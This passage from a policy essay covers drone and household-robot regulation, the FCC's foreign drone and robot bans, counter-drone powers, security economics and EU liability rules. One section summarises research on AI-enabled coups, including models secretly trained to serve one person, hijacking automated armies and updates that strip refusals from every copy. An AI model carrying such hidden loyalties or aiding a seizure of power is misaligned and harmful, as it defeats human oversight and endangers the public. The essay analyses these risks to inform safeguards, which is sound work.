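The toy exemption is part of a much broader American policy. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most electronic devices before they go on sale, added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List. Listed products cannot receive new authorisations. According to FCC (2026), national security agencies had concluded that foreign drones could be used for attacks, surveillance and data theft, and that relying on them weakened American industry.

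The policy has grown since then:

| Date | FCC action | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Blocks new models of foreign-made drones and critical components | In force |
| January 2026 | Exempts drones that the Pentagon has cleared and products that count as American-made | Extended to January 2028 |
| 17 July 2026 | Proposes to stop imports and marketing of some models it had already authorised, from nine companies | Proposal |
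| 28 July 2026 | Blocks new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids | In force |
| August 2026 | Takes comments on restricting drones with "military-grade" features | Proposal |

None of the measures in force affects drones people already own, and shops can still sell models that the FCC authorised before the list changed. Even the proposal of 17 July would not make it illegal to fly existing drones, as sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) stresses. So the ban will change the mix of drones in use in the US slowly, as old ones wear out.

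DJI (2026) has petitioned a federal appeals court to overturn its FCC listing, arguing that the agency exceeded its authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment. In August, another appeals court ordered a lower court to reconsider DJI's place on a separate Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*). That ruling does not lift the FCC's restrictions.

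The proposal on "military-grade" features shows how hard it is to single out dangerous abilities. It would cover thermal cameras, laser sensors and systems that spray aerosols, even on some models the FCC has approved (Popa, 2026, *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*). Search-and-rescue teams use thermal cameras to find missing people, and farmers use drones to spray crops. Timm (2026), in *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban*, objects that any one of seven capabilities would bring a drone under the proposal, whatever its size or payload. A rule against dexterous robot hands would have the same problem, since most customers would be paying for dexterity.

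The extension to robots depends on whether a robot was made outside the United States, not on who can update it, which is odd for a safety measure. Robots that an American company makes in a factory abroad are restricted. A robot assembled in America from foreign parts may not be, because, as Steptoe points out, only the drone category explicitly includes components. Companies that apply for an exemption do have to disclose foreign ownership and influence, which is closer to the real concern.

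The FCC's rules were meant to keep attackers out, but they would have made existing machines less safe by blocking changes to listed devices, including security patches, so the agency issued waivers. Drones it had already authorised can receive software updates until at least January 2029, and *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports a similar allowance for robots. If the waivers lapse while the machines are still in use, nobody will be able to patch them legally.

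Restricting a dominant supplier is also expensive. DroneXL, a strong critic of the ban, reported that a survey of 25 state transportation departments found 467 grounded or restricted drones, and that Wisconsin's department had lost its whole fleet. A government that waited to act until one foreign maker had supplied most care robots would face a worse choice, because some owners could not manage without their robots.

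### Bringing a drone down

When a drone is somewhere it should not be, someone may have to stop it in the air. Police or soldiers can jam its radio link, take over the link with a false signal, catch the drone in a net or shoot it. Each method can hurt bystanders or disrupt other aircraft, so American law long reserved these powers for a few federal agencies. GAO reported in 2024 that plans for responding to drones near airports expected local police to arrive first, even though those police generally had no authority to bring one down. The SAFER SKIES Act, passed by Congress in December 2025, lets trained state and local officers bring down drones in some circumstances.

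Jamming works best on a drone that depends on a radio signal from its operator. Many consumer models hover, land or fly home when they lose the signal. A drone following a stored route may continue, and some drones in the war in Ukraine are controlled through a fibre-optic cable, so they have no radio link to jam. A robot that runs its AI model onboard may also keep operating without a signal.

### What the same machines do in a war

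Civilian drones have a good safety record in peacetime. Owners have flown millions of them for more than a decade, and the drones have killed very few people. No small consumer drone appears to have brought down an airliner. This is evidence for letting households control capable machines, because most owners could have done much more harm than they did.

It is doubtful how much regulation has done to keep deaths low. Nearly all the common models that A83 detected weigh 3 pounds or less, and most flights were slow and close to the operator. Light machines with well-meaning owners would have caused few deaths under almost any rules. Many flights also exceeded the altitude limits, so it is hard to argue that strict compliance kept people safe.

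A small drone can become a weapon when its owner's intentions change. Islamic State attached explosives to small drones in Iraq and Syria, and both armies in Ukraine have used small drones in enormous numbers. The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine counted at least 395 civilians killed by short-range drones from February 2022 to April 2025. DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 and says it has condemned and tried to prevent the use of its products in combat, according to Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026). But soldiers kept buying its drones through resellers.

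In June 2025 Ukraine hid small drones in lorries, drove them close to Russian air bases and launched them at parked bombers. Ukraine said it used 117 drones. That was enough to destroy aircraft Russia could not easily replace, because each drone started near its target. Ukraine's security service had planned the attack for about a year and a half, so it doesn't show what one angry person could do. But it does suggest that some targets require only hundreds of machines, and no registry or operator test would have affected such an attacker.

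The peacetime and wartime records are compatible. Rules on owners reduce accidents and casual offences among people who mostly want to obey. They protect much less against an organised attacker, who can buy unregistered machines, build them from parts or remove the software limits, just as people remove safeguards from AI models.

### Robots behind closed doors

Much of drone regulation depends on drones flying in a shared space under one authority. The FAA can close the airspace over a fire because it governs all outdoor airspace. No agency has similar power over the inside of a home. Police generally need a warrant or an emergency to enter one, and a robot can do harm indoors without anyone outside noticing.

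Remote ID would work badly for robots in homes. A signal too weak to leave the house would be useless to police, but if it reached the street, burglars could use it to learn which homes had a $20,000 robot and perhaps whether it was switched on. The maker could instead report each robot's activity over the internet, but this would create the central record that many people would want to avoid.

The operator's location would also be less useful for robots than for drones. Police who received a drone's signal could usually find the operator within a kilometre, whereas the owner of a NEO is supposed to be able to pilot it from anywhere in the world. A hijacked robot's identity number would lead police to its owner rather than the hijacker, so even identifying every owner in a botnet of 200,000 robots would not reveal the attacker. Registration would still be valuable during an outbreak because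 it would help police warn owners and find the machines.

Geofencing might be simpler for robots than for drones. A drone needs data on thousands of airports, prisons and temporary closures, whereas a household robot could have one default boundary, the front door. It would recognise the door with its cameras, because satellite positioning is unreliable indoors. A locked boundary would not protect the people inside, but it would make it much harder to gather hijacked robots in one place. The owner would sometimes want to take the robot to a relative's house, so somebody would need the power to unlock the boundary.

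The tools used to regulate drones are more useful once a robot is in the street. Other people can see it, the police can approach it, and broadcasting its identity no longer reveals what a family keeps at home. RAND researchers have proposed beacons on robots and signals that keep them out of sensitive places. Both ideas suit public spaces better than private ones. Regulators could require makers to build in a beacon that switches on automatically whenever the robot leaves home, because very few of the drone owners who had to add a module themselves did so.

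## Spread control as a safeguard against seizure of power

Registries, beacons and remote stops protect the public only while the people who operate them respect the law. A president might refuse to leave office, a general might arrest the cabinet, or the head of a robot company might turn its machines on the country. The people most likely to seize power this way already hold a lot of it, so moving robots from households to governments or large companies could make a seizure more likely.

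The case for spreading control starts from the fact that anyone who wanted to seize a country or crush its people has so far needed thousands of others to cooperate. Robots could do the work of those people, and whoever commanded the robots would need very few allies. A free society should therefore not let a few people command most of its robots. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* warned in 2014, before the present boom in AI, that leaders might be tempted to use an army of robot soldiers to take over the government.

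### Why plotters have needed so many people

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, and about half failed. Plotters often fail because people they rely on won't act. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Crowds got in their way, many of the soldiers did as little as they could, and within three hours lawmakers voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later credited both the citizens and the reluctant soldiers with making that vote possible.

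The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is to be exposed. Suppose each person the plotters approach has a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they need three people, the chance that none refuses is 86% (0.95³). If they need a hundred, the chance is about 0.6%.

Refusal is a less reliable safeguard than the calculation implies, because the calculation assumes that each person decides independently, and real soldiers don't. Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghanaian coups for the book *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other, so they join whichever side they expect to win. A plotter who captures the radio station and sounds in control may get thousands of soldiers who dislike the coup to join it.

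Human soldiers can also turn on a legitimate government. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of Chile, where Salvador Allende's coalition raised its share of the vote from 36% in 1970 to 44% in March 1973. The army overthrew Allende six months later. An army of robots that obeyed only the elected government might have saved Chilean democracy, but it would also obey an elected president who cancelled the next election.

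Repression needs cooperation for much longer than a coup does. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a government can't do too much harm to the population its soldiers and police come from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. The population can also revolt as a last resort. AI could weaken both restraints by replacing soldiers and by helping the state predict unrest and stop it early.

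### How machines could take their place

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of the danger, which Davidson also discussed in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The paper describes three ways to seize power that wouldn't require owning any robots. A head of state could openly insist that military AI obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve one person, and the loyalty might go unnoticed until armies and ministries were using the model. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover and break into other people's systems.

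Hacking is another route to seizing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack on an automated army can give its weapons to the attacker, whereas most other attacks only destroy them. Alt and colleagues estimate that in a sufficiently automated military, the number of people who must agree to a coup falls from thousands to a few at the top.

The number of machines needed depends on whether the plotters want to capture a government or hold down a country. The Turkish army said that 8,651 of its members, about 1.5% of its personnel, took part in the failed coup of 2016, so a few thousand capable machines might be enough to occupy the ministries of a capital. Holding a hostile country takes far more. James Quinlivan of RAND found in 1995 that Britain had needed about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants in Northern Ireland and Malaya, which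 would mean a million for a country of 50 million people. If each humanoid replaced one person, that would be far more humanoids than manufacturers have built so far. Drones, automated surveillance or a population too frightened to resist could lower the number considerably.

The plotters would also need a working economy. In March 1920, right-wing troops led by Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin almost unopposed, but civil servants ignored their orders, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days. Robots that could run the power stations, railways and offices might have changed that outcome, though robot soldiers would not have. Ordinary commercial robots therefore matter to this argument even if nobody arms them, because a fleet that can do most of a country's work can also be used to break a general strike.

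Perhaps the machines themselves could refuse to take part in a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI systems not to help with coups, having outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful ones. A model that reliably refused illegal orders would have one advantage over a human army, because no copy of it would give in to fear or join the winning side. But one update could remove the refusal from every copy. The model might also misjudge which orders are illegal, because both sides in a coup usually claim to be the lawful government.

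### What a household robot could do about it

Even if all of this is right, it doesn't follow that households should control their own robots. Household robots would be bad at deterring a tyrant by fighting back. A light, soft-bodied NEO would be no match for an army's armoured vehicles and drones. An owner could give the robot a rifle, but the owner could carry the same rifle, and many owners would shoot more accurately than the robot.

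Household control is more convincing as a way to keep robots out of a tyrant's hands, and it doesn't require the robots to resist anyone. Robots with cameras and microphones in every bedroom would be more useful to a secret police force than any network of informers. If only the household could command its robot and see what it records, the police would have to go from home to home instead of sending one order to a company. Household control would also protect people who rely on a robot to cook or to help them out of bed, because nobody outside the household could punish them for their opinions by switching it off.

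Both benefits disappear if the household owns the robot but its maker can update it. Selling a million such robots would give more power to the maker and to any government that could give the maker orders. Having ten makers would help against a rogue chief executive, but it would help less against a president with emergency powers, who could send the same order to ten companies almost as easily as to one.

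Governments sometimes divide armed force among rival organisations to make a coup harder, which political scientists call counterbalancing. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that the equivalent for computer systems works only if no single coalition can block every path to recovery. In mathematics, a group that contains at least one member needed for each path is called a hitting set. Suppose ten makers could each order their own robots to stop, but all ten rented servers from the same cloud company. That company alone would be a hitting set, because it could block all ten stop orders by cutting off the servers. The number of makers is therefore a poor guide to safety until somebody has checked for small hitting sets.

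### The record of armed citizens

Private guns are the nearest precedent for putting physical force in the hands of households, and many Americans defend them as a check on tyranny. The evidence for that view is weak. David Kopel, Carlisle Moody and Howard Nemerov compared 59 countries in 2008 and found that those with more guns per person tended to have more political freedom and less corruption. But free and prosperous countries may let more people buy guns. The pattern also has large exceptions. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated that in 2017 civilians had about 53 guns per 100 people in Yemen, which has had decades of authoritarian rule and civil war, and fewer than one per 100 in Japan, a stable democracy.

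Evidence from past uprisings suggests that weapons don't make them more likely to succeed. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which sought to remove a government or end an occupation. They found that 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. People may be more likely to turn to violence against the harshest regimes, which would make it look less effective than it is. Chenoweth later reported that since 2010 success rates had fallen to under 34% for nonviolent campaigns and about 8% for violent ones.

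Chenoweth and Stephan say one of the main reasons nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones is that unarmed crowds are better at persuading soldiers to change sides. This makes automation more worrying, because a crowd can't win over robots by appealing to shame or family ties. Automation doesn't make armed resistance more promising, since violent campaigns mostly failed even against human armies.

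Armed citizens also don't always side with democracy. In 1898, armed white supremacists in Wilmington, North Carolina, forced out the elected city government, which included Black officials, and killed Black residents, probably dozens. In Albania in 1997, crowds took more than half a million weapons from army depots after pyramid schemes wiped out many families' savings. The uprising helped bring down an increasingly authoritarian government, but about 2,000 people died in the disorder.

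Dividing force among official bodies has also had mixed results. Erica De Bruin studied security forces in 110 countries for *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). Coups were less likely to succeed where rulers had set up presidential guards or militarised police to balance the army. But resentment of these rivals sometimes provoked new coup attempts, and having two armed camps could turn a coup into a civil war. Robots commanded by private groups might add to this danger, since a faction that risks machines instead of its own members has less reason to avoid a fight.

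The comparison with guns is imperfect because whoever holds a gun can use it, and its manufacturer cannot disable it remotely. A robot has that independence from its manufacturer only if it runs offline and under its owner's command.

### Spreading power without spreading weapons

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at Harvard and OpenAI, argues more broadly in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (July 2026) that nobody should have "a monopoly on intelligence", whether a government, a safety-minded laboratory or a well-behaved AI. Barak thinks the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, which didn't require its presidents to be saints. Barak works on AI safety and accepts that the risks are real, but points out that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period too, and thinks that in hindsight the loss of freedom wasn't worth it.

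Barak wants developers to build the distribution of power into AI from the start, because a society may not be able to reach a decentralised future by centralised means. Barak doesn't explain how to do this, and the essay is about access to intelligence in general, not robots. A million people with capable AI advisers could expose a corrupt minister or organise a strike without any robots. Much of the protection Barak wants may therefore be available without the physical risks of giving everyone a strong and dexterous machine.

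In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to a central authority. This offers a test for deciding what to spread. His main example is an imagined pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus in a breath, and about 60% of people follow the devices' instructions to wear masks or stay at home. The outbreak ends within two months without coercion.

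Buterin also criticises people who want to decentralise everything while paying too little attention to defence. Where attacking is easier than defending, he expects either a catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and then never gives up power. This is a serious objection to handing out general-purpose robots, since a robot that can nurse a patient can also build a bomb. But he is just as critical of central control, because the danger often comes from the centre. He thinks armies are the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and governments usually exempt their own armies from safety rules.

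By Buterin's standard, a society should first spread the things that make robots easier to resist, such as strong doors and switches that physically cut a robot's power. It could then spread the robots themselves more freely. He mentions Switzerland as a model of defence, and its militia is a useful compromise between an armed public and a professional army. Swiss soldiers may keep their rifles at home, but the state trains them, organises their units and, since 2007, has kept nearly all the ammunition.

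Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence, takes a more radical position. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he proposes running such an AI on a worldwide network of ordinary computers with no central owner. He doesn't claim that decentralisation is always safe. He names seven conditions, or "hinges", on which the answer depends:

- whether advanced AI needs giant data centres that governments can watch
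- whether people can see what the AI is doing
- how suddenly it improves
- whether someone can split off a copy and run it alone
- whether a large network stays ahead of such copies
- whether AI helps attackers more than defenders
- whether those in charge are both well-meaning and competent

Goertzel cares most about copying, so he doesn't think publishing a model's weights is enough. He wants a system whose intelligence depends on the whole network, so that a stolen copy would soon fall behind. The network he recommends is his own project, but he acknowledges that a group that gained an edge in biology alone might still cause a catastrophe, that a determined state might rebuild the network's abilities elsewhere, and that rich participants might gain control of the voting.

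For robots, the last of these weaknesses is the most serious. If a million robots depended on one shared intelligence and worked badly without it, they would be a single fleet, even if no company owned the network. Whoever won control of the votes could command or update all of them. Goertzel's design would replace a chief executive with an electorate, which might be an improvement, but it would also make leaving harder for a household.

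### A few operators under the law

Opponents of spreading control can accept that robots make coups easier and still prefer a small number of operators. Regulators can license a few companies, inspect their software, make them pay for damage and stop them quickly. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars about three weeks after the accident that led the company to recall its 950 cars. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. If 950 households had owned those cars and maintained their own software, the state would have had to deal with each household separately.

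Democracies can also restrain powerful institutions without arming anyone. A legislature can refuse to pay for a robot army or put its parts under separate commanders, and a court can declare an order illegal. In South Korea in 2024, the decisive act against martial law was a vote in the legislature. These methods have a much better record than armed households, and they don't leave a million machines available for crime.

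Judges and legislators have no force of their own. When a court rules against a president, it relies on police and soldiers to obey the ruling, or at least not to obey the president. If robots under the president's command have replaced those people, the court may have nobody left to rely on. Having only a few operators also makes it easier to threaten or replace them all. The argument for relying on institutions therefore holds only if the robots answer to more than one authority, and a licence alone does not ensure that.

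Armed households and supervised fleets would both do little against a leader who dismantles democracy gradually. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research finding that elected leaders now erode democracy more often by steadily expanding their own powers than by a classic coup. A president who packs the courts and takes over the broadcasters may never give an order that a soldier or robot would have grounds to refuse.

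A recent American case shows that governments worry about the makers too. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, after a dispute in which the company objected to possible uses of its Claude models for mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026) reports the Pentagon's argument that the military could not rely on a company that might withdraw its technology at any time. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In a separate case under a different rule, a judge in California had found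 that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism.

The case concerned language models, but the same fear applies to any robot that its maker can update. An army has good reason not to depend on a supplier that could disable its equipment during a war. But a supplier that can refuse is also one of the few remaining equivalents of the soldier who won't fire on a crowd. If governments buy only from makers that give up that power, they will be safer from their suppliers, but the public will lose a protection against its government. Leaving the power with the makers also has a drawback, because nobody elected them.

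### Who will own the fleets

Markets may largely determine who controls embodied AI before any legislature does. Alt and colleagues expect physical AI to concentrate economic power more than chatbots do, because a fleet owner has to pay for machines and their upkeep as well as computing. They fear that a few fleet owners will keep most of what the robots produce, while people do badly paid jobs that the machines can't yet do.

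Fleets might displace household ownership partly because they can spread a robot's price over more hours of work. As a rough calculation, suppose a $20,000 robot lasts five years. A household that uses it for two hours a day gets 3,650 hours of work, at about $5.50 an hour before repairs and electricity. A company that rents the same robot out for twelve hours a day gets 21,900 hours, at about 90 cents an hour. The company has to pay for moving the robot between customers, and heavy use might wear it out sooner, but it could cover considerable extra costs and still charge less per hour than the household would pay to own one.

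Households may end up owning a great many robots despite the expense, just as they own cars. Most private cars are parked more than 90% of the time, but people still buy them because they want one available at any moment. Someone who needs help getting to the toilet at night will want a robot in the house rather than wait twenty minutes for one.

Owning embodied AI systems would not be enough to give people control of them. Barak recalls that hobbyists in the 1970s wanted small, cheap computers to free people from the mainframes of companies like IBM. Hundreds of millions of households came to own such computers, but by 2002 a single company supplied and updated the operating system on nearly all of them.

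## Why owners and makers underinvest in security, and what the law requires

Many owners of those home computers never installed security updates, and much of the damage fell on other people. Robot owners may have just as little reason to pay for protection.

Suppose that keeping a robot secure costs its owner $50 a year in fees and effort, saves the owner $10 a year in expected losses, and saves other people $100. Society would gain $60 a year overall, but the owner would lose $40 and so declines. If a million owners make the same choice, society forgoes $60 million a year. Better information would not change their minds, because they would still lose $40 a year by keeping their robots secure. Changing their decision would take a fine, subsidy or legal duty worth more than $40 a year to each owner.

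Makers also have reason to underinvest in security. A customer can compare the prices of two robots and watch them fold a shirt, but can't see which company protects its servers better. A maker that spends more on security may therefore lose sales to one that doesn't. Publicity helps a little, and seems to have made SharkNinja fix its security flaw sooner.

### When protection depends on other people

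An owner may also decline to invest in security because other people's carelessness makes it less useful. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) gives the example of two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. Even if one airline screens its own bags, a bomb can still reach its planes in an unscreened bag transferred from the other.

In their example, a bomb costs an airline $1,000, and screening costs $185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb itself. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 10% chance that a bomb arrives from that airline. The table shows one airline's expected cost.

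| | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | $185 | $285 |
| Doesn't screen | $200 | $280 |

If the other airline screens, an airline saves $15 by screening too. If the other doesn't, screening adds $5 to the airline's costs, because it may lose the plane anyway. So either both airlines screen or neither does, and neither gains by changing alone. If neither screens, both would be better off if they both did.

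In general, let *p* be the chance of a loss that starts with an unprotected member, *q* the chance of catching one from another unprotected member, and *L* the size of the loss. If the other airline is unprotected, screening is worth buying only if its cost *c* satisfies

c < pL(1 − q)

Computers are worse, because a bomb explodes once but an infected computer can infect every other computer on its network. With *n* computers, none of them protected, the condition becomes

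c < pL(1 − q)^(n − 1)

With the airline figures, an owner would pay up to $180 for protection on a network of two computers, about $77 on a network of ten, and little more than a dollar on a network of fifty.

This describes a robot on a badly protected server quite well, since a strong password is of little use if an intruder can send commands through the maker. It describes a patch for a Bluetooth flaw less well, because the patch keeps a worm out whichever neighbour's robot carries it. Kunreuther and Heal treat vaccination as a separate case for a similar reason, because the more people get vaccinated, the less the next person needs to, so some people don't. Persuading enough airlines to screen might lead all the rest to follow, whereas each newly patched robot slightly weakens the next owner's reason to patch. Neither effect changes the $50 example, in which the owner declines whatever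 other people do.

### The weakest owner and the best researcher

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes systems by whose effort determines their reliability. A city's protection may depend on the total work put into its wall, on the wall's lowest point or, if there are several walls, on the highest one. If two people put in efforts *x*₁ and *x*₂, the effective effort is *x*₁ + *x*₂ in the first case, the smaller of the two in the second and the larger in the third. Each person weighs their effort against their own benefit from a working system and ignores the benefit to others.

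Robot risks fall into all three groups:

| Risk | What safety mostly depends on | Likely effect of adding owners |
|---|---|---|
| A worm that needs many robots | Total effort, measured by how many robots have the patch | More robots to patch, and little reason for each owner to do it |
| Catastrophic misuse of one robot | The least restrained owner | Worse |
| An undiscovered flaw in shared software | The best researcher who looks for it | Better, if the maker acts on reports |
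| A takeover of the maker's server | The weakest part of the maker's defences | Little, except that a bigger fleet is a better target |

In Varian's model, when a system's reliability depends on everyone's total effort, the person with the most to gain per dollar spent does all the work and the others contribute nothing. A maker is the obvious candidate to do that work, because it can patch every household's robots, while one household can't patch its neighbours'. When reliability depends on whoever takes the least care, adding people with different costs makes the system less reliable, because care will be unusually expensive for at least one of them.

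The best argument here for letting many people examine their robots is that they can find flaws. The researchers who exposed the Shark and Unitree flaws needed a lot of skill but only a few machines, and other owners could benefit without doing anything. But it is also true that only one attacker has to succeed.

Varian also considers an attacker who weighs effort against reward. The attacker gives up if defending takes little effort compared with what the defender could lose, and attacking takes a lot of effort compared with what the attacker could gain. A household protects one robot, while an attacker who finds a shared flaw may gain control of a million, so only the maker has enough at stake to match the attacker.

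### When a well-meaning owner underestimates a danger

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, released a dozen or two European rabbits, expecting them to "do little harm". Many others could have done the same, but it took only one person who misjudged the risk, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives this as a possible example of a general problem. If any one of many people can take a step that affects everybody, then even if they all mean well, the person most likely to take it is the one who most overestimates its benefits or underestimates its dangers.

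Suppose a step would do harm, and each person's estimate of its value is the true value plus a random error. If each person has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the step worthwhile, the chance that at least one of *N* people takes it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If an action's true value is one standard deviation of error below zero, one person has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile, and there is about a 50% chance that at least one of four people will. Among a million robot owners, at least one could make this mistake even about an action that looks obviously dangerous. If the true value were five standard deviations below zero, only about one owner in 3.5 million would misjudge it, but there would still be a 25% chance that at least one of a million did.

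An owner might remove a robot's force limit to help a disabled relative, or make the more serious mistake of publishing the method. The unilateralist's curse applies to companies too. If ten makers can each release the weights of a dangerous robot model, the public depends on all ten judging the danger correctly.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should be less willing to do so when more others could also act. They might talk to the others first, or assume their own estimate is the most optimistic in the group and correct for that. This is good advice for a robotics hobbyist, but a government could not expect a million strangers to follow it.

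The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against conformity, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. A researcher who publishes a flaw against the maker's wishes is acting unilaterally, and tokay0 seems to have helped Shark's customers by doing so. Handing every decision to one maker would remove the curse, but if that maker misjudged a danger, the mistake would affect the whole fleet. The conformity principle is most useful for irreversible steps.

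### Who could pay

Makers can usually provide security most cheaply. If writing and testing patches for a million identical robots costs $5 million a year, that is $5 per robot, a tenth of what each owner would have paid in the first example. The maker would probably add the $5 to the price. A security requirement is meant to have this effect, because customers would not have chosen to pay for the protection separately.

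Ordinary insurance gives insurers little reason to charge less for a well-protected robot. Kunreuther and Heal point out that an insurer covers its own customer's losses whoever caused them, so it gains nothing when that customer protects the neighbours. A single insurer that covered everyone would gain from that protection. Requiring liability insurance, as many countries do for cars, might also work, because the insurer would pay for harm the robot did to others and would want its customers to install patches.

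Insurers are less suited to covering a mass hijacking of robots. Car accidents happen at different times, whereas one security flaw could produce 100,000 claims on the same day. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required its members to exclude some state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. Private insurers are therefore least willing to cover the losses most relevant to a catastrophe.

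Internet providers can reach a household that ignores its robot's maker. In 2019 Orçun Çetin and colleagues published an experiment with a Dutch provider whose customers had devices infected with the Mirai malware. When the provider restricted a customer's connection to a page that explained the problem, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days. Emails on their own had no measurable effect. Mirai was unusually easy to remove, since restarting a device cleared it, and a provider might hesitate to cut off a robot that somebody relied on to get out of bed. But the result suggests that owners will act when inaction has immediate consequences for them.

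The state could pay for work that nobody else has a reason to do, such as patching robots whose maker has gone out of business. Taxpayers who don't own robots would help pay for this, which is fair only to the extent that insecure robots endanger them too.

### Liability on owners and on makers

Lawmakers could also make whoever fails to take precautions pay for the harm. In the first example, an owner who had to pay the other $100 would willingly buy the $50 protection. But collecting from owners is hard. If 200,000 hijacked robots together caused $20 million of damage, each owner's share would be $100, less than the cost of suing, and most owners would not have known anything was wrong.

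Varian's results suggest different rules for makers and owners. When security depends on everyone's total effort, the party who can prevent failure most cheaply should pay for the losses, even if it wasn't careless. When security depends on the weakest member, this strict liability doesn't generally produce the right amount of care, and a better rule is to set a standard and charge only people who fall below it. A sensible combination would make makers pay for harm from flaws in their products, and make owners pay only for harm from clear carelessness, such as turning off automatic updates or removing a safety limit.

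The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes fairly close to this. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Software, including AI models, counts as a product. A maker must compensate people for harm from a defect even if the maker was not negligent. Poor cybersecurity can be a defect, and so can the lack of a security update if the maker controls updates.

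A maker can't reduce its liability for a defect by showing that a hacker exploited it. But a court may award less to an injured owner who carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the harm. Liability therefore depends more on who controls the software than on who owns the machine, which suits robots that households own and makers update.

Victims still have to prove the defect and its connection to the harm. Courts can order companies to hand over evidence, and can presume a defect where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers people who suffer injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data, so a business knocked offline by a robot botnet would need another legal basis for a claim.

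Liability is weakest for catastrophes, because no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a maker worth $1 billion has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the maker's expected loss is at most $10 million, or 1% of its value, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Someone has to make such a company take precautions before anything goes wrong.

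### What product-security rules require

The main rules that apply to home robots are recent, and several have yet to take effect:

| Rule | Date | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| UK connected-product security law | In force since 29 April 2024 | No shared default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, and a published minimum period for updates |
| EU security rules for wireless devices | In force since 1 August 2025 | Protection of networks and personal data |
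| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | In force since 11 September 2026 | Report flaws that attackers are using, and severe incidents |
| EU Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Control systems that withstand foreseeable attacks |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | From 11 December 2027 | Secure design, security updates and handling of reported flaws |

The Cyber Resilience Act is the most important of these because it covers almost any product that connects to another device or network (McCann FitzGerald, *Cyber Resilience Act*). Companies used to disclose flaws mainly through voluntary arrangements (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*). They must now send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

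The reporting duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using, which leaves a large gap. There was no sign that criminals had exploited SharkNinja's flaw, so the company could probably have taken the same 141 days to fix it without having to notify any authority. From December 2027 makers will have to fix vulnerabilities "without delay", which is vague but would at least give regulators a rule to enforce.

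Makers will also have to support a product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time. The period should reflect how long the product is likely to be used, so a humanoid that lasts ten years should get longer support. A maker that is closing must warn its customers and the authorities, but it doesn't have to set money aside for future patches. Under the act, owners of a robot like Moxie would therefore have had notice of the shutdown but no one to maintain their robots afterwards. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but they have little effect on a bankrupt company.

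The EU's Machinery Regulation requires makers to protect safety functions against tampering and to get an outside assessment of some safety systems that learn. It clearly applies to a humanoid robot in a warehouse. It applies less clearly to the same robot sold for housework, because it excludes many electrical household appliances that other EU rules cover.

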